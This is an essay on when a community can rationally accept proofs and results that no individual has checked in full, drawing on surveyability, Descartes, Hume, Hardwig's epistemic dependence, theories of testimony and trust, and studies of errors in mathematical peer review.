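# Rational Trust in Results No Human Has Checked End to End

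## What it means that no one has checked a result

People treat many results in mathematics and the sciences as settled although no single person has gone through the whole case for them. Some of these results have proofs spread over the work of a hundred authors, some have proofs that include a computation far too long to do by hand, and some now have proofs written by AI systems. These results raise the question of when a community can rationally treat a result as established, and build on it, if no member has seen all the reasons for it.

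A mathematician who studies symmetry may need, halfway through a proof, to know what finite simple groups there are. (These are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as the primes are the building blocks of whole numbers.) The mathematician cites the classification of finite simple groups, a published theorem that lists them, in one line. Nobody calls the citation careless, though the theorem's proof fills thousands of pages in dozens of papers by a large team, and Landsman and Singh (2023), in *Is mathematics a game?*, suspect that only the team itself has read them. Mathematicians also trust theorems with shorter proofs that they haven't read. In *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014), a mathematician writes that he would bet "without hesitation" on a famous theorem of complex analysis whose proof he has never seen, because the theorem is old and important and many people must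 have checked and used it.

To check the group theorist's new result end to end, one person would have to follow every step of the argument for it, including the proof of each result it relies on. A referee does much less, checking that the classification implies what the new paper needs without checking the proof of the classification itself.

Such a check may be missing simply because nobody has done it. The classification runs to something over ten thousand journal pages, which is five or six years of reading at five pages a day. A determined person could do it, and a doubter can at least open whichever paper looks weakest. In other cases no lifetime is long enough. The steps are all on paper and each is legible, but there are too many of them, and the most that people can do is divide them up. Or the steps may exist only as a machine's computation. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved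 in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check a finite set of configurations, a task that, as *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) puts it, "no human could perform by hand". A doubter can rerun the program or study its code, but has no text of the steps to read. (Someone could print the steps, of course, and would then have a text that no lifetime is long enough to read.)

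### Surveying a proof

Philosophers call the missing property surveyability. A proof is surveyable if a competent person can take it in and verify it by reading. Enayat (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that such a proof need not be short or easy. The reader also need not grasp it all at once.

The idea became prominent through Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote around 1939 that "a mathematical proof must be surveyable" and tied this demand to copying. He thought people call a structure a proof only if they can easily reproduce it and tell with certainty whether the copy is the same proof. Mühlhölzer (2006), in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable*, treats Wittgenstein's comparison with copying a picture as key. The handwriting may change, but what is essential must stay the same. Fery (2014), in *Wittgenstein's Relation to Formalism*, contrasts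 proofs with experiments. A scientist repeats an experiment by restoring the set-up, and it is still the same experiment if the outcome differs. Repeating a proof means reproducing every step and the result, so a different result would make it a different proof. Hacker (2009), in *Proof in mathematics*, adds that an experiment can contain a hidden process that produces the outcome without anyone knowing how, but that a proof, in Wittgenstein's view, cannot contain such a process.

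David Hilbert had also wanted proofs to be surveyable, but he meant almost the opposite by it. He looked for certainty in signs so simple that nobody could mistake one for another, such as strokes on paper. Wittgenstein thought that strokes were exactly what made a proof unsurveyable. Floyd (2023), in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, prints a row of ten strokes beside a row of eleven, and hardly anyone could tell them apart without counting. Hacker explains that, on Wittgenstein's view, somebody who makes an unsurveyable derivation of 25 × 25 = 625 surveyable by switching to decimal notation has produced a proof where there was none before. The same disagreement applies to formal proofs, which are written out in a logical language so that a program can check every inference. They are the sort of object Hilbert had in mind, but very few people would want to copy one out.

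Floyd reports Mühlhölzer's view that surveyability in Wittgenstein's sense has nothing to do with mathematical understanding. A patient clerk could copy a proof without checking any of it, and it is the checking that bears on whether to believe the result. Büttner (2017), in *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty*, objects that Wittgenstein's demand does not describe how people actually use the word "proof". That seems right, since mathematicians readily speak of the proof of the classification. It is probably better, then, to treat surveyability as a property that a proof may have fully, partly or not at all, rather than as a requirement for being a proof. Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, proposes a distinction between local and global surveyability, which fits the classification well. A specialist can survey any one of the papers, but perhaps no one has surveyed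 the whole. Without global surveyability, a community has no one who can vouch for the entire proof from having surveyed it themselves.

### What a reader has and what a citer has

Warrant is whatever makes it reasonable to believe a claim. Someone who follows a surveyable proof from start to finish has a priori warrant, meaning that reasoning alone justifies the belief. The group theorist who cites the classification also has warrant, but it comes from testimony, which means taking someone else's word as a reason to believe. This warrant is not a priori because it depends on facts about the world, such as whether the authors were competent and whether anyone has since announced a hole. One person may therefore know a theorem a priori while a colleague knows it because a journal printed it. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this kind of dependence is often rational. Mathematicians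 were arguably already bringing an empirical element into mathematics whenever they cited papers they had not read, before Thomas Tymoczko complained that the four-colour proof had introduced one.

A community can relate to a result in several ways, and arguments about unread proofs go wrong when they confuse them. Members may simply believe the result. *Reading mathematical proofs as narratives* mentions that computers had verified the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, in billions of instances. Most number theorists believed the hypothesis long before its proof in 2026, but they did not yet know it, because there could still be a counterexample among the unchecked cases. Knowledge requires that the result be true and that the justification for believing it be strong enough to rule out a lucky guess.

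A community accepts a result when it treats the result as established and builds on it. Number theorists who were privately sure of the Riemann hypothesis had not accepted it in this sense, because they still wrote "if the Riemann hypothesis holds" at the head of their theorems. Mathematicians drop that condition once the community accepts a result. According to *Enquête sur les modes d'existence des êtres mathématiques* (2018), a judgement that enough competent people share becomes a sort of "mathematical fact", which any mathematician may rely on without testing it personally. The essay holds that the field's size and rapid growth have made this arrangement necessary.

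Acceptance does not guarantee truth. The number theorist Andrew Granville has written about accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. A community that accepted a false theorem did not know it to be true, however good its reasons were. But its acceptance may still have been rational. That depends on the justification people had at the time, so a later refutation does not by itself show that they judged badly.

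It is less clear whether a community can know something that none of its members knows. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) holds that a group that divides the labour can know and maintain a result and have warrant for it. A sceptic would reply that the group has only each specialist's separate knowledge, plus a good deal of trust that the pieces fit together. Much of the dispute is about whether that trust can count as part of what makes the group's belief knowledge. It can be rational to accept a result without settling this dispute, because both sides agree that the trust can be well or badly placed.

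Understanding a result, unlike knowing or accepting it, requires grasping why it is true. Hacker also reads Wittgenstein as holding that a proof shows both that one proposition follows from another and why it does. Enayat takes the four-colour controversy to have made explicit that a proof can certify a conclusion without showing why it is true. A community can therefore know and accept a theorem that nobody understands.

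### Descartes and Hume on long proofs

Long proofs troubled philosophers well before there were computers. In the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished treatise on method, René Descartes allowed two routes to certain knowledge. In intuition, the mind sees a simple truth so clearly that no room for doubt remains. In deduction, it moves from one such truth to the next. He noticed that long deductions have a weakness, because a thinker who reaches the end no longer has the beginning in view, so the deduction is "borrowing its certainty from memory".

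Rule VII gives the example of someone who has worked out, in separate acts of thought, how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but does not yet see how A relates to E. The remedy is to run through the series several times in one continuous movement, faster each time, until memory has hardly anything left to do and the whole series seems present at once. Haste is dangerous, though, because "the least oversight immediately breaks the chain".

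The cure works for five terms but not for ten thousand pages. Descartes partly saw this, since he remarks in the same rule that often "nobody could live long enough" to go through every relevant item. He advises sorting the items into classes and examining a class, or one member of it, instead of everything. Mathematicians do something similar when they reduce an infinite problem to finitely many cases, which helps unless there are too many cases to check in a lifetime.

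Descartes would not, however, ask somebody else. In Rule III he warns against settling a question by how many people hold each view. On a difficult question, he says, a few people are more likely to have found the truth than many, and even if all the authorities agreed, learning their teachings would be history and not science. Yet relying on memory looks much like relying on testimony. A person who checked a lemma in March and uses it in June, after forgetting the details, is relying on their own earlier verdict. Descartes could reply that this person did see the link once, which someone who trusts a colleague never has. That difference is real, but it does not make a verdict the person reached while tired in March more likely to be correct than a careful colleague's.

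In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume began with the likelihood of being correct. He held that the rules of demonstration are certain but that the people who apply them can make mistakes, so anyone who reasons through a proof must also judge how often such reasoning has gone wrong before. In this way "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Hume observed that no mathematician fully trusts a new discovery at first. The mathematician's confidence grows with each pass through the proof, grows more when friends approve, and is greatest after "the universal assent and applauses of the learned world".

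Hume gives friends more weight than rereading. He does not explain why in this passage, but a plausible reason is that an author who has missed a gap once is apt to miss it again, while a friend may notice it. He also mentions merchants, who do not rely on anyone's arithmetic in a long account. They set the account out in an "artificial structure" that gives more assurance than the accountant's skill and experience could. This procedure provides a check without improving anyone's understanding of the numbers.

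Hume next argues that not even the simplest steps are strictly certain. Nobody is certain of a very long sum. But a long sum is just a series of additions of two numbers, and if each addition were certain, the total would be too. Descartes could answer that the doubt comes from relying on memory between steps. The disagreement hardly matters in practice, because on either account a small risk of error at each step adds up to a large one over enough steps.

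Hume then went too far, arguing that repeated corrections would leave no belief at all. He reasoned that the judgement about one's own reliability is also fallible, so it needs a correction, which needs another, and each reduces belief further. That doesn't follow, because a quantity can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. If you start with 1 and subtract 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, the result never falls below 1/2. Hume himself thought that nobody could live by the sceptical conclusion, since nature compels people to judge as it compels them to breathe.

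Wittgenstein asked whether a multiplication would really be more certain for having been checked twenty times. In Floyd's account, rechecking an ordinary calculation has to stop somewhere, or the activity is no longer calculation. She allows that repeated checking plays a different role in a very large formal proof.

### Two simple answers

Someone who shares Descartes's distrust of authority may want a strict rule that we accept only what some person has surveyed. *Passages of Proof* contains a similar definition of a theorem as a statement that one mathematician could check alone and at least two or three others could confirm, each working alone. It also reports that the mathematician Edward Swart called the four-colour result an "agnogram" rather than a theorem. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, three computer scientists who attacked the formal verification of programs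 in 1979, lend the rule some support. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) interprets them as holding that readers confer trustworthiness on a proof, so an unreadable proof has none.

It is unclear whether the rule requires surveying every result a proof cites. If it does, the classification probably fails, and so does each paper that relies on it, which would mean giving up a great deal of mathematics. If it doesn't, the classification may pass paper by paper, but then the rule loses its appeal, because no one person has surveyed the whole case for the classification.

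The other simple answer is to accept whatever reliable experts accept. This is close to what people do. According to a remark quoted in *Passages of Proof*, mathematicians believe a claimed proof on the word of "just a few people" until they hear otherwise. This rule would allow the group theorist to cite the classification, and it would allow the bet in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*. But only outsiders can use it. If every specialist accepted the classification because the other specialists did, their agreement would give no one a reason to believe it. Somebody must have examined something, whether part of the argument, a program's code or a proof checker's output, and had a good reason to trust what they saw. When a machine has produced a proof that no one has read, the experts have no reader to defer to, so advice to follow the experts doesn't help them.

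## When another person's word is a good enough reason

Someone who follows the experts believes a claim without having the evidence for it. Descartes would have called such a belief history, not science. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that following the experts is often the most rational thing a person can do. People are epistemically dependent, in his sense, when they have good reason to believe something only because others have the evidence for it.

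### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could perhaps track down the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he doesn't have time to do it for all of them. Suppose a cancer researcher has studies which prove that laetrile, a supposed remedy, doesn't cure cancer. A patient has never seen the studies but has good reasons to think the researcher did the work needed to find out. Hardwig claims that the patient then has good reasons to believe laetrile doesn't work. More generally, if you have good reasons to think someone else has good reasons for a belief, you have good reasons to share it.

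Hardwig thinks the researcher's word gives the patient an odd kind of reason to believe laetrile is useless, because it isn't evidence for that claim. The case against laetrile gets no stronger when the patient hears about the studies. If another researcher produced contrary data, the first researcher's studies might answer it, but the patient's confidence in that researcher would not. Many readers will disagree with Hardwig, since a competent researcher's word surely makes it more likely, from the patient's standpoint, that the drug is useless, and that is what most people mean by evidence. Hardwig anticipates this objection and says most of his argument still holds if we grant that the patient's reasons depend on the researcher's. That dependence seems hard to deny. If nobody had done the studies, there would be no evidence behind the patient's reasons, so a sound chain of deference has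 to end with someone who has the evidence.

The hearer may lack the training to do the expert's inquiry, or the talent to get that training, and may be unable to judge the evidence or even understand it. Hardwig describes his own "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" and suspects that he could never possess the evidence for relativity, however hard he worked. He still counts his belief in relativity as rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he finds absurd. This argument shows what follows from rejecting deference, but it doesn't explain what makes deference reliable, and a stubborn enough sceptic could accept those consequences.

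Hardwig also defends a stronger claim, that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Immanuel Kant had made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error. Hardwig answers that anyone who followed the rule everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layman's objection to what an expert says may be a good one, but only people with the expert's training can tell. An amateur who thinks they have found a gap in the classification of finite simple groups should therefore show it to a group theorist and, in nearly all cases, believe the answer, even if the objection still looks sound to them. They could ask other group theorists whether the first one is any good, but then they would be depending on those people instead.

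But if the experts disagree and the layman can't tell which of them are best, Hardwig thinks the layman should suspend judgement. A layman may also refuse to defer if there is reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such personal objections matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself.

### A paper with ninety-nine authors

Experts also rely on other people's word for much of their work, and mathematicians disagree about how far to allow this. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) quotes a description of a "schism" in which one party holds that nobody should use a result without having understood its entire proof. That rule can be hard to follow. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, quote the mathematician Thomas Hales on a fundamental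 theorem of Frederick Almgren's, whose proof filled a 1,728-page preprint. Hales thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year, and he wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to justify citing the theorem.

Hardwig's main example comes from physics. In 1983 a team published a measurement concerning charmed particles, which exist for a tiny fraction of a second, in an article with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, described the work to Hardwig. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. A few members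 drafted the three-and-a-half-page article, and the team met to argue over it.

No one person could have done this experiment, and Hardwig adds that many authors of such a paper will not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, while most theorists couldn't have run the experiment. Nor was there much point in anyone's repeating it, since Bugg expected a better technique within three years. (A theorem doesn't go out of date like this, which gives mathematicians a lasting reason to go back and check.)

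Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, reports a distinction between opaque and translucent dependence on other people's word. Dependence is opaque when the hearer lacks the expertise to gather and analyse the evidence, and translucent when the hearer has the expertise but has left the work to others. When a group theorist cites the classification, their dependence on any one paper in it is probably translucent. An experimental physicist's dependence on the theorists is mostly opaque, and so is an outsider's dependence on experts for nearly everything they believe about physics or group theory.

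Hardwig then asks who, in cases like the physics paper, knows the result. Suppose Ann has proved one lemma and Bob another. Carla knows that Ann has proved hers and derives a further result from it. Dev knows what Bob and Carla have established and derives a theorem from both. None of the four has all the evidence for the theorem. One answer is that Dev knows it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that the four know it as a community, so Dev may say "we know" but not "I know". This second answer keeps the old idea that a knower has the evidence, but gives up the idea that a knower is always a person. The only other option Hardwig sees is to deny that cooperative research produces knowledge, which he does not defend.

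In his 1985 paper, Hardwig let the reader choose between the communal and vicarious answers. In *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Miller and Freiman associate the communal answer with that paper and the vicarious answer with its 1991 sequel. On either answer, Dev should build on the lemmas only if there is good reason to think Ann, Bob and Carla did their parts properly.

### What the hearer has to trust

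On Rolin's account, Hardwig's 1991 paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, argues that the reason to accept a speaker's word is the speaker's character. The speaker must be honest, both about believing the claim and about having good reasons for it. They must also know what counts as a good reason in the field, have taken care, and have an accurate sense of where their own knowledge stops. Hardwig thought that even competence depends on character, since people acquire and keep it through self-discipline and persistence. *Contextual Trust* (2023) notes that he called this trust "blind", though he saw it as the foundation of much modern knowledge.

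Hardwig used an example from mathematics as well, Louis de Branges's 1984 proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions that never send two points of a disc to the same place. Such a function, suitably scaled, has a series expansion

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

and the conjecture is that |aₙ| ≤ n for every n, so that the coefficients cannot grow too fast. ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) recounts that de Branges had announced other results that turned out to be invalid, so mathematicians did not immediately believe him.

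De Branges was due to visit the Soviet Union that spring. Few people had given his proof serious attention when he arranged to lecture on it in Leningrad, according to Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem*. He had proved a stronger conjecture by I. M. Milin, who lived in Leningrad and could attend with his students. The proof also used an inequality that Richard Askey and George Gasper had studied for unrelated reasons. The Leningrad mathematicians went through the argument, filled in a few gaps and accepted it. De Branges thanked them for their confirmation in his 1985 paper, *A Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture*.

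Mathematicians could reasonably doubt de Branges's proof without thinking him dishonest, even though the proof was correct. He had sincerely announced several false results, which showed that his own confidence was a poor guide, and that bears on the last of Hardwig's four conditions. The doubters changed their minds because other people had read the proof, not because they had learned anything new about his character. In *The role of testimony in mathematics*, Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen find that many mathematicians will not rely on a proof they haven't checked until a number of experts say that they have checked it. Hardwig's focus on the character of a single witness seems to suit a physics collaboration better than it suits mathematics. Character still matters in mathematics, though, because anyone who accepted the theorem on the word of the Leningrad seminar needed its members to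 be honest, competent and careful, and to know when they were out of their depth.

### Does the hearer have evidence after all?

Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether a person's word can justify a belief by itself. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) calls this the dominant problem in the field. Reductionists hold that the justification must come from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference, so a hearer needs positive grounds for thinking the speaker reliable. Geist and colleagues name Hume as the model reductionist. Anti-reductionists treat testimony as a basic source of justification, like memory. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner credits Thomas Reid and Tyler Burge with the view that people have a general entitlement to believe what others tell them, other things being equal.

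The reductionists Elizabeth Fricker and Jonathan Adler think Hardwig exaggerates the hearer's ignorance. As Miller and Freiman summarise the objection, a hearer normally has plenty of indirect evidence, such as agreement between several people's reports, some knowledge of those people's sincerity and competence, and experts' records of true predictions. If that evidence is enough for knowledge, trust isn't blind and nobody has to choose between vicarious knowledge and a knowing community.

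Much of this applies to mathematics. The group theorist knows that other specialists use the classification and that some of them would be delighted to find a gap in it. Predictions help less, because an outsider can see whether an eclipse happens on time but can't test most theorems that way. A mathematician's past proofs can serve as a track record instead, but de Branges's earlier faulty proofs made others doubt his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which was correct.

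Boaz Miller has defended Hardwig with a pair of cases. Two scientists each announce a discovery in good faith, one with solid evidence and the other with defective evidence. A colleague who has the same information about both believes them both, but gains knowledge only from the scientist whose evidence is solid. The colleague's own evidence can't explain the difference, so part of what justifies the belief must be evidence that somebody else has. This is a good argument about knowledge, but it doesn't show that the colleague was any less rational in believing the scientist with defective evidence. A reductionist can say that rationality depends on the colleague's own information, which was the same in both cases. The reductionists therefore seem to have the better case about when to accept an unread result. People who build on such a result should have some reason to think that somebody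 has checked it.

Rolin points out that collecting evidence about every source could take as much work as studying the original evidence, which would defeat the purpose of trusting anyone. Scientists can judge a collaborator's competence from past work, but they mostly take honesty for granted, since past good behaviour doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new circumstances. She would let people assume, at least sometimes, that a source is trustworthy until they have a reason to doubt it. In practice, scientists usually rely on a mix of evidence and trust. In Susann Wagenknecht's study of research groups, which Rolin cites, scientists questioned their collaborators and compared the answers with what they already knew. They came to understand part of the evidence this way and took the rest on trust.

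In 2014, Klemens Kappel offered an account of how belief based on trust could amount to knowledge. He treats trust as a disposition to believe what a source asserts without first working out whether the source is reliable. The disposition must be discriminating, so that it responds to good sources and not to bad ones, and sensitive to defeaters, so that the person stops believing when a reason for doubt comes up. If the members of a social system trust in this way, each of them can know what the system as a whole has found out, and Kappel argues that they could not do so without trust. The proposal will appeal mainly to reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A group theorist who has learned to cite from good journals, and who drops a lemma as soon as a colleague reports a gap in it, may meet both conditions without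 ever having assessed a journal. But the journals must in fact be good, which the theorist's habit of trusting them does not ensure.

### Incentives instead of character

If scientists had enough to lose by lying, perhaps nobody would need to ask about their character. Miller and Freiman describe a 1987 model by Michel Blais that treats honest reporting as a move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can play tit for tat, starting honestly and then copying the other's last move. A cheat then loses the benefit of future cooperation, so even a selfish player does better by being honest. In *Policing Epistemic Communities*, Bruner (2013) builds a related model in which scientists can investigate their peers' findings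 as well as do their own research.

Karen Frost-Arnold objects that real collaboration often doesn't fit the game. Some researchers ask a colleague for information only once. Some never find out that a colleague has deceived them, and a graduate student who does find out is rarely able to retaliate against a professor. Closer surveillance might not help either, because scientists who feel distrusted may stop trying to deserve trust. Hardwig had also complained about weak sanctions and concluded that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". Rolin thinks incentives and character supplement each other, which seems sensible. Incentives have a further limit in mathematics, because tit for tat punishes liars, and a mathematician who sincerely believes a faulty proof isn't lying. Rewards may encourage such a person to be more careful without enabling them to see the mistake.

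### Trusting a person and relying on a thing

People rely on shelves without trusting them in the way they trust a friend. When a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner can be disappointed but not betrayed. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main attempts to explain the difference. For Annette Baier, to trust people is to count on their goodwill and not merely on their habits. For Katherine Hawley, trust depends on a commitment instead. Someone may come to rely on the leftovers of a colleague who always brings too much lunch, but has no right to feel betrayed on a day when there are none, unless the two had planned to eat together.

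We can treat what someone says like any other piece of evidence, or we can trust them for the truth of it, a distinction Keren (2012) draws in *Knowledge on Affective Trust*. Someone who relies on a thermometer needs to know only that it works, while someone who believes a mathematician's report also depends on the mathematician's honesty and care. This is why Hardwig's list is longer than a list for an instrument would be. Karen Jones holds that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which leaves open whether an AI system could be such an agent.

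*Science Without Trust* (Machery, 2025) argues that research could go on if scientists stopped trusting each other and merely relied on each other, so long as they chose whom to rely on by genuine signs of competence and good intentions. Machery doesn't deny that scientists do trust each other. In his terms, trusting scientists means believing and acting on the assumption that they have good reasons for what they report. Relying on them is weaker, since it means assuming only that they can have good reasons and are trying to. No baseball manager should trust a batter to get a hit, since the best career average on record is .366, but managers have to rely on batters. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from a stranger who isn't sure of the way, and will ask again on meeting someone else.

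This is plausible for much day-to-day collaboration, but less so for accepting a theorem. People who merely rely on a result, in Machery's sense, believe only that it might be true. Number theorists have more confidence than that in the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't accept it as a theorem. Accepting a theorem on somebody else's word means assuming that they have a proof, which is trust as Machery defines it. Also, a baseball team can win even if most of its batters fail, but a proof that uses ten cited results needs all ten to be true. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only about a 35 per cent chance that all ten were true.

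### Where deference fails

A person can trust responsibly and still be deceived. *In Trust We Trust* (Levy, 2022) discusses three authors who sent 20 hoax papers to journals in gender studies and similar fields, and had seven accepted before suspicion forced them to stop. It also discusses a neuroscientist who invented an anthropology professor on Twitter and came under suspicion only after announcing the professor's death from COVID-19. Levy argues that the people deceived in these cases had behaved responsibly. No scientist has time to verify more than a tiny part of the work they use, and he thinks trying to be less trusting would do more harm than good unless fraud became very common.

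Mathematicians are less exposed to invented data, because the proof is on the page, but more exposed to false reports of checking. A referee who approves a proof may have read every line or only the introduction, and readers can't tell which from the published paper.

A chain of deference can also fail when nobody lies. A mathematician cites a theorem in a new paper, assuming that a referee checked it. But Geist and colleagues report that many mathematicians consider correctness the author's problem, not the referee's. One mathematician said in an interview that a busy referee who receives a famous colleague's 50-page paper tends to believe it, thinking "he's publishing it, not I". So the reader relies on the referee, who relies on the author's reputation, and the author may have relied on earlier papers that were reviewed the same way. In the worst case, nobody in the chain has the evidence,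 and further citations add none because they all depend on the same missing check.

Folk theorems are results that mathematicians generally take to be known although nobody can point to a published proof. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* observes that writing out a proof can be thankless, since referees may reject the paper as unoriginal even though they can't cite an earlier proof. Some folk theorems are harmless because any competent mathematician could prove them on the spot. For the others, it would be worth asking who has seen a proof.

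Hardwig concedes that deference is impossible for a layman who cannot find out who the experts are. Rolin reviews five kinds of evidence that Alvin Goldman thought a layman could use to choose between rival experts, and each has its problems. Performance in debate may reflect a talent for rhetoric. The number of experts on each side means little if most of them are repeating one guru's opinion. Other experts can appraise the rivals, but then the layman has to choose among those experts too. Spotting bias takes expertise, though financial ties are easier to find. A track record is useful only to someone who can recognise a success, and success in one domain may not carry over to another.

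De Branges's later career is an awkward case for all five. In 2004, after working on the Riemann hypothesis for 25 years, he put online what he said was a proof. *The Strange Case of Louis de Branges*, in the London Review of Books, found no evidence that any mathematician had read it. By then he had made some false announcements and proved one celebrated theorem that his colleagues had been slow to believe. An outsider who wanted to defer to the experts might not have found one who had read the proof.

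## How a community checks a proof too long for one reader

Deferring to experts only makes sense if some of them have examined the proof, but when a proof is very long, each expert has usually examined at most part of it. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that a proof is "only one step in the direction of confidence" and that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. An author explains the proof to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft if they find it believable, and sends it to a journal, whose referees read it. Mathematicians who believe the published version put it into their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. If this continues long enough without trouble, they consider the theorem established.

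How much confidence the process deserves depends on how many errors get through it.

### Authors and referees

The author checks first. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and on about a hundred referees' reports on correctness. The interviewees agreed that the main responsibility lies with the author, though one added that it was "also 85% the responsibility of the referee". Authors know their material better than anyone else, but they are badly placed to find a hidden mistake because they would already have fixed any they could see. One editor complained of junior mathematicians who won't build on their own results until a journal has accepted them. If the referee meanwhile trusts the author, each relies on a check that the other hasn't made.

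Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* describes how editors at the top journals first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether a paper matters. They look for someone to check the proofs only if the answer is favourable. Top journals may ask two or more people to check them, but most journals ask just one because the work is so slow. It typically takes eight to ten hours, and some referees had spent 50 hours or even six weeks on a single paper.

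Few referees read line by line. An expert who has already thought about a problem knows where the difficulty must come, so one interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37. Referees study such places closely, along with anything suspicious, such as a result that looks too strong for its methods. They skip what seems plausible. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part carefully and "simply believed the second part". This selective reading is a sensible use of limited time, but it lets through mistakes that look plausible.

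Referees rarely find outright errors. More often they can't follow a step and ask the author to explain it, which the author can usually do. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the referee Nick Katz emailed him one question after another, and Wiles answered them until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Wiles and Richard Taylor needed a year to repair it. Very few papers are checked this closely. In the opinion of the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed at all.

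Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors in 2009 and got 13 replies. Six editors wanted referees to check every proof in detail, and five wanted them to check some. On average, the respondents thought that about 52 per cent of referees did a good job of checking correctness. These are impressions from a tiny sample, but the editors had read a great many referees' reports.

The same study measured how often referees agree on whether to accept a paper, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Referees for one mathematics conference scored 0.78, while the average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. Mathematicians seem to have something more definite to agree about. But referees can also agree because they trust the same famous author or find the same false step plausible, so these figures don't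 show that the referees were right.

The algebraist George Bergman read papers that referees had already passed, and read them unusually carefully, when he reviewed them for *Mathematical Reviews*. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, went through all 84 of Bergman's reviews and judged that 28 of them reported a serious error. In 11 of the 28, a stated result was incorrect. The papers were not a random sample, they were all in Bergman's own area, and Lamport had to judge which errors were serious. Still, if the figures are anywhere near typical, a published proof is faulty much more often than its theorem is false.

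### Seminars and later use

Mathematicians also present proofs in seminars and lectures, where an author has to answer questions on the spot. Most of the audience follows the main ideas without checking the details. Katz sat through Wiles's lecture course on his proof without noticing the flaw that Katz later found as a referee.

In *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, describes an error in a paper he wrote in 1992–93 on motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered this himself in 1999 or 2000, while he was giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma as stated could not be repaired, but he proved a weaker and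 more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications. The corrected argument came out in 2006.

This explains why years of use hadn't revealed the mistake. People notice that a lemma is false when it leads them to something they know to be wrong. Here, everything they had derived from the false lemma also followed from the weaker true one, so they never reached a contradiction. Years of successful use are good evidence for the results people have drawn from a lemma but weaker evidence for the lemma itself, and somebody who applies it in a new way may be the first to derive a false result.

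Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that mistakes are usually found when someone, often the original author, tries to use a result or prove it another way. Important papers therefore get the most scrutiny, while a mistake in a paper that nobody reads may never be found. But people who use a result can also spread its errors. Among the first 51 papers Bergman reviewed, two contained false theorems because they relied on two of the others. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors. Greiffenhagen also heard about a doctoral student who had checked all his own computations but still had a false result because a published paper he relied on was wrong.

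Voevodsky thought his case reflected a general pattern in which readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

### Second proofs and published corrections

A second proof can support a theorem even if the first is wrong. De Millo and colleagues mention that the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, has more than fifty proofs, so a fault in one would hardly matter. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew a paper at the last moment because of a fatal mistake that the referee had missed, and two years later someone else proved the same result. But few people will spend years on a second proof when the first runs to thousands of pages.

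Sometimes the second argument contradicts the first. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced incompatible results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then supported the American result, and the Japanese group went back to thinking about the problem.

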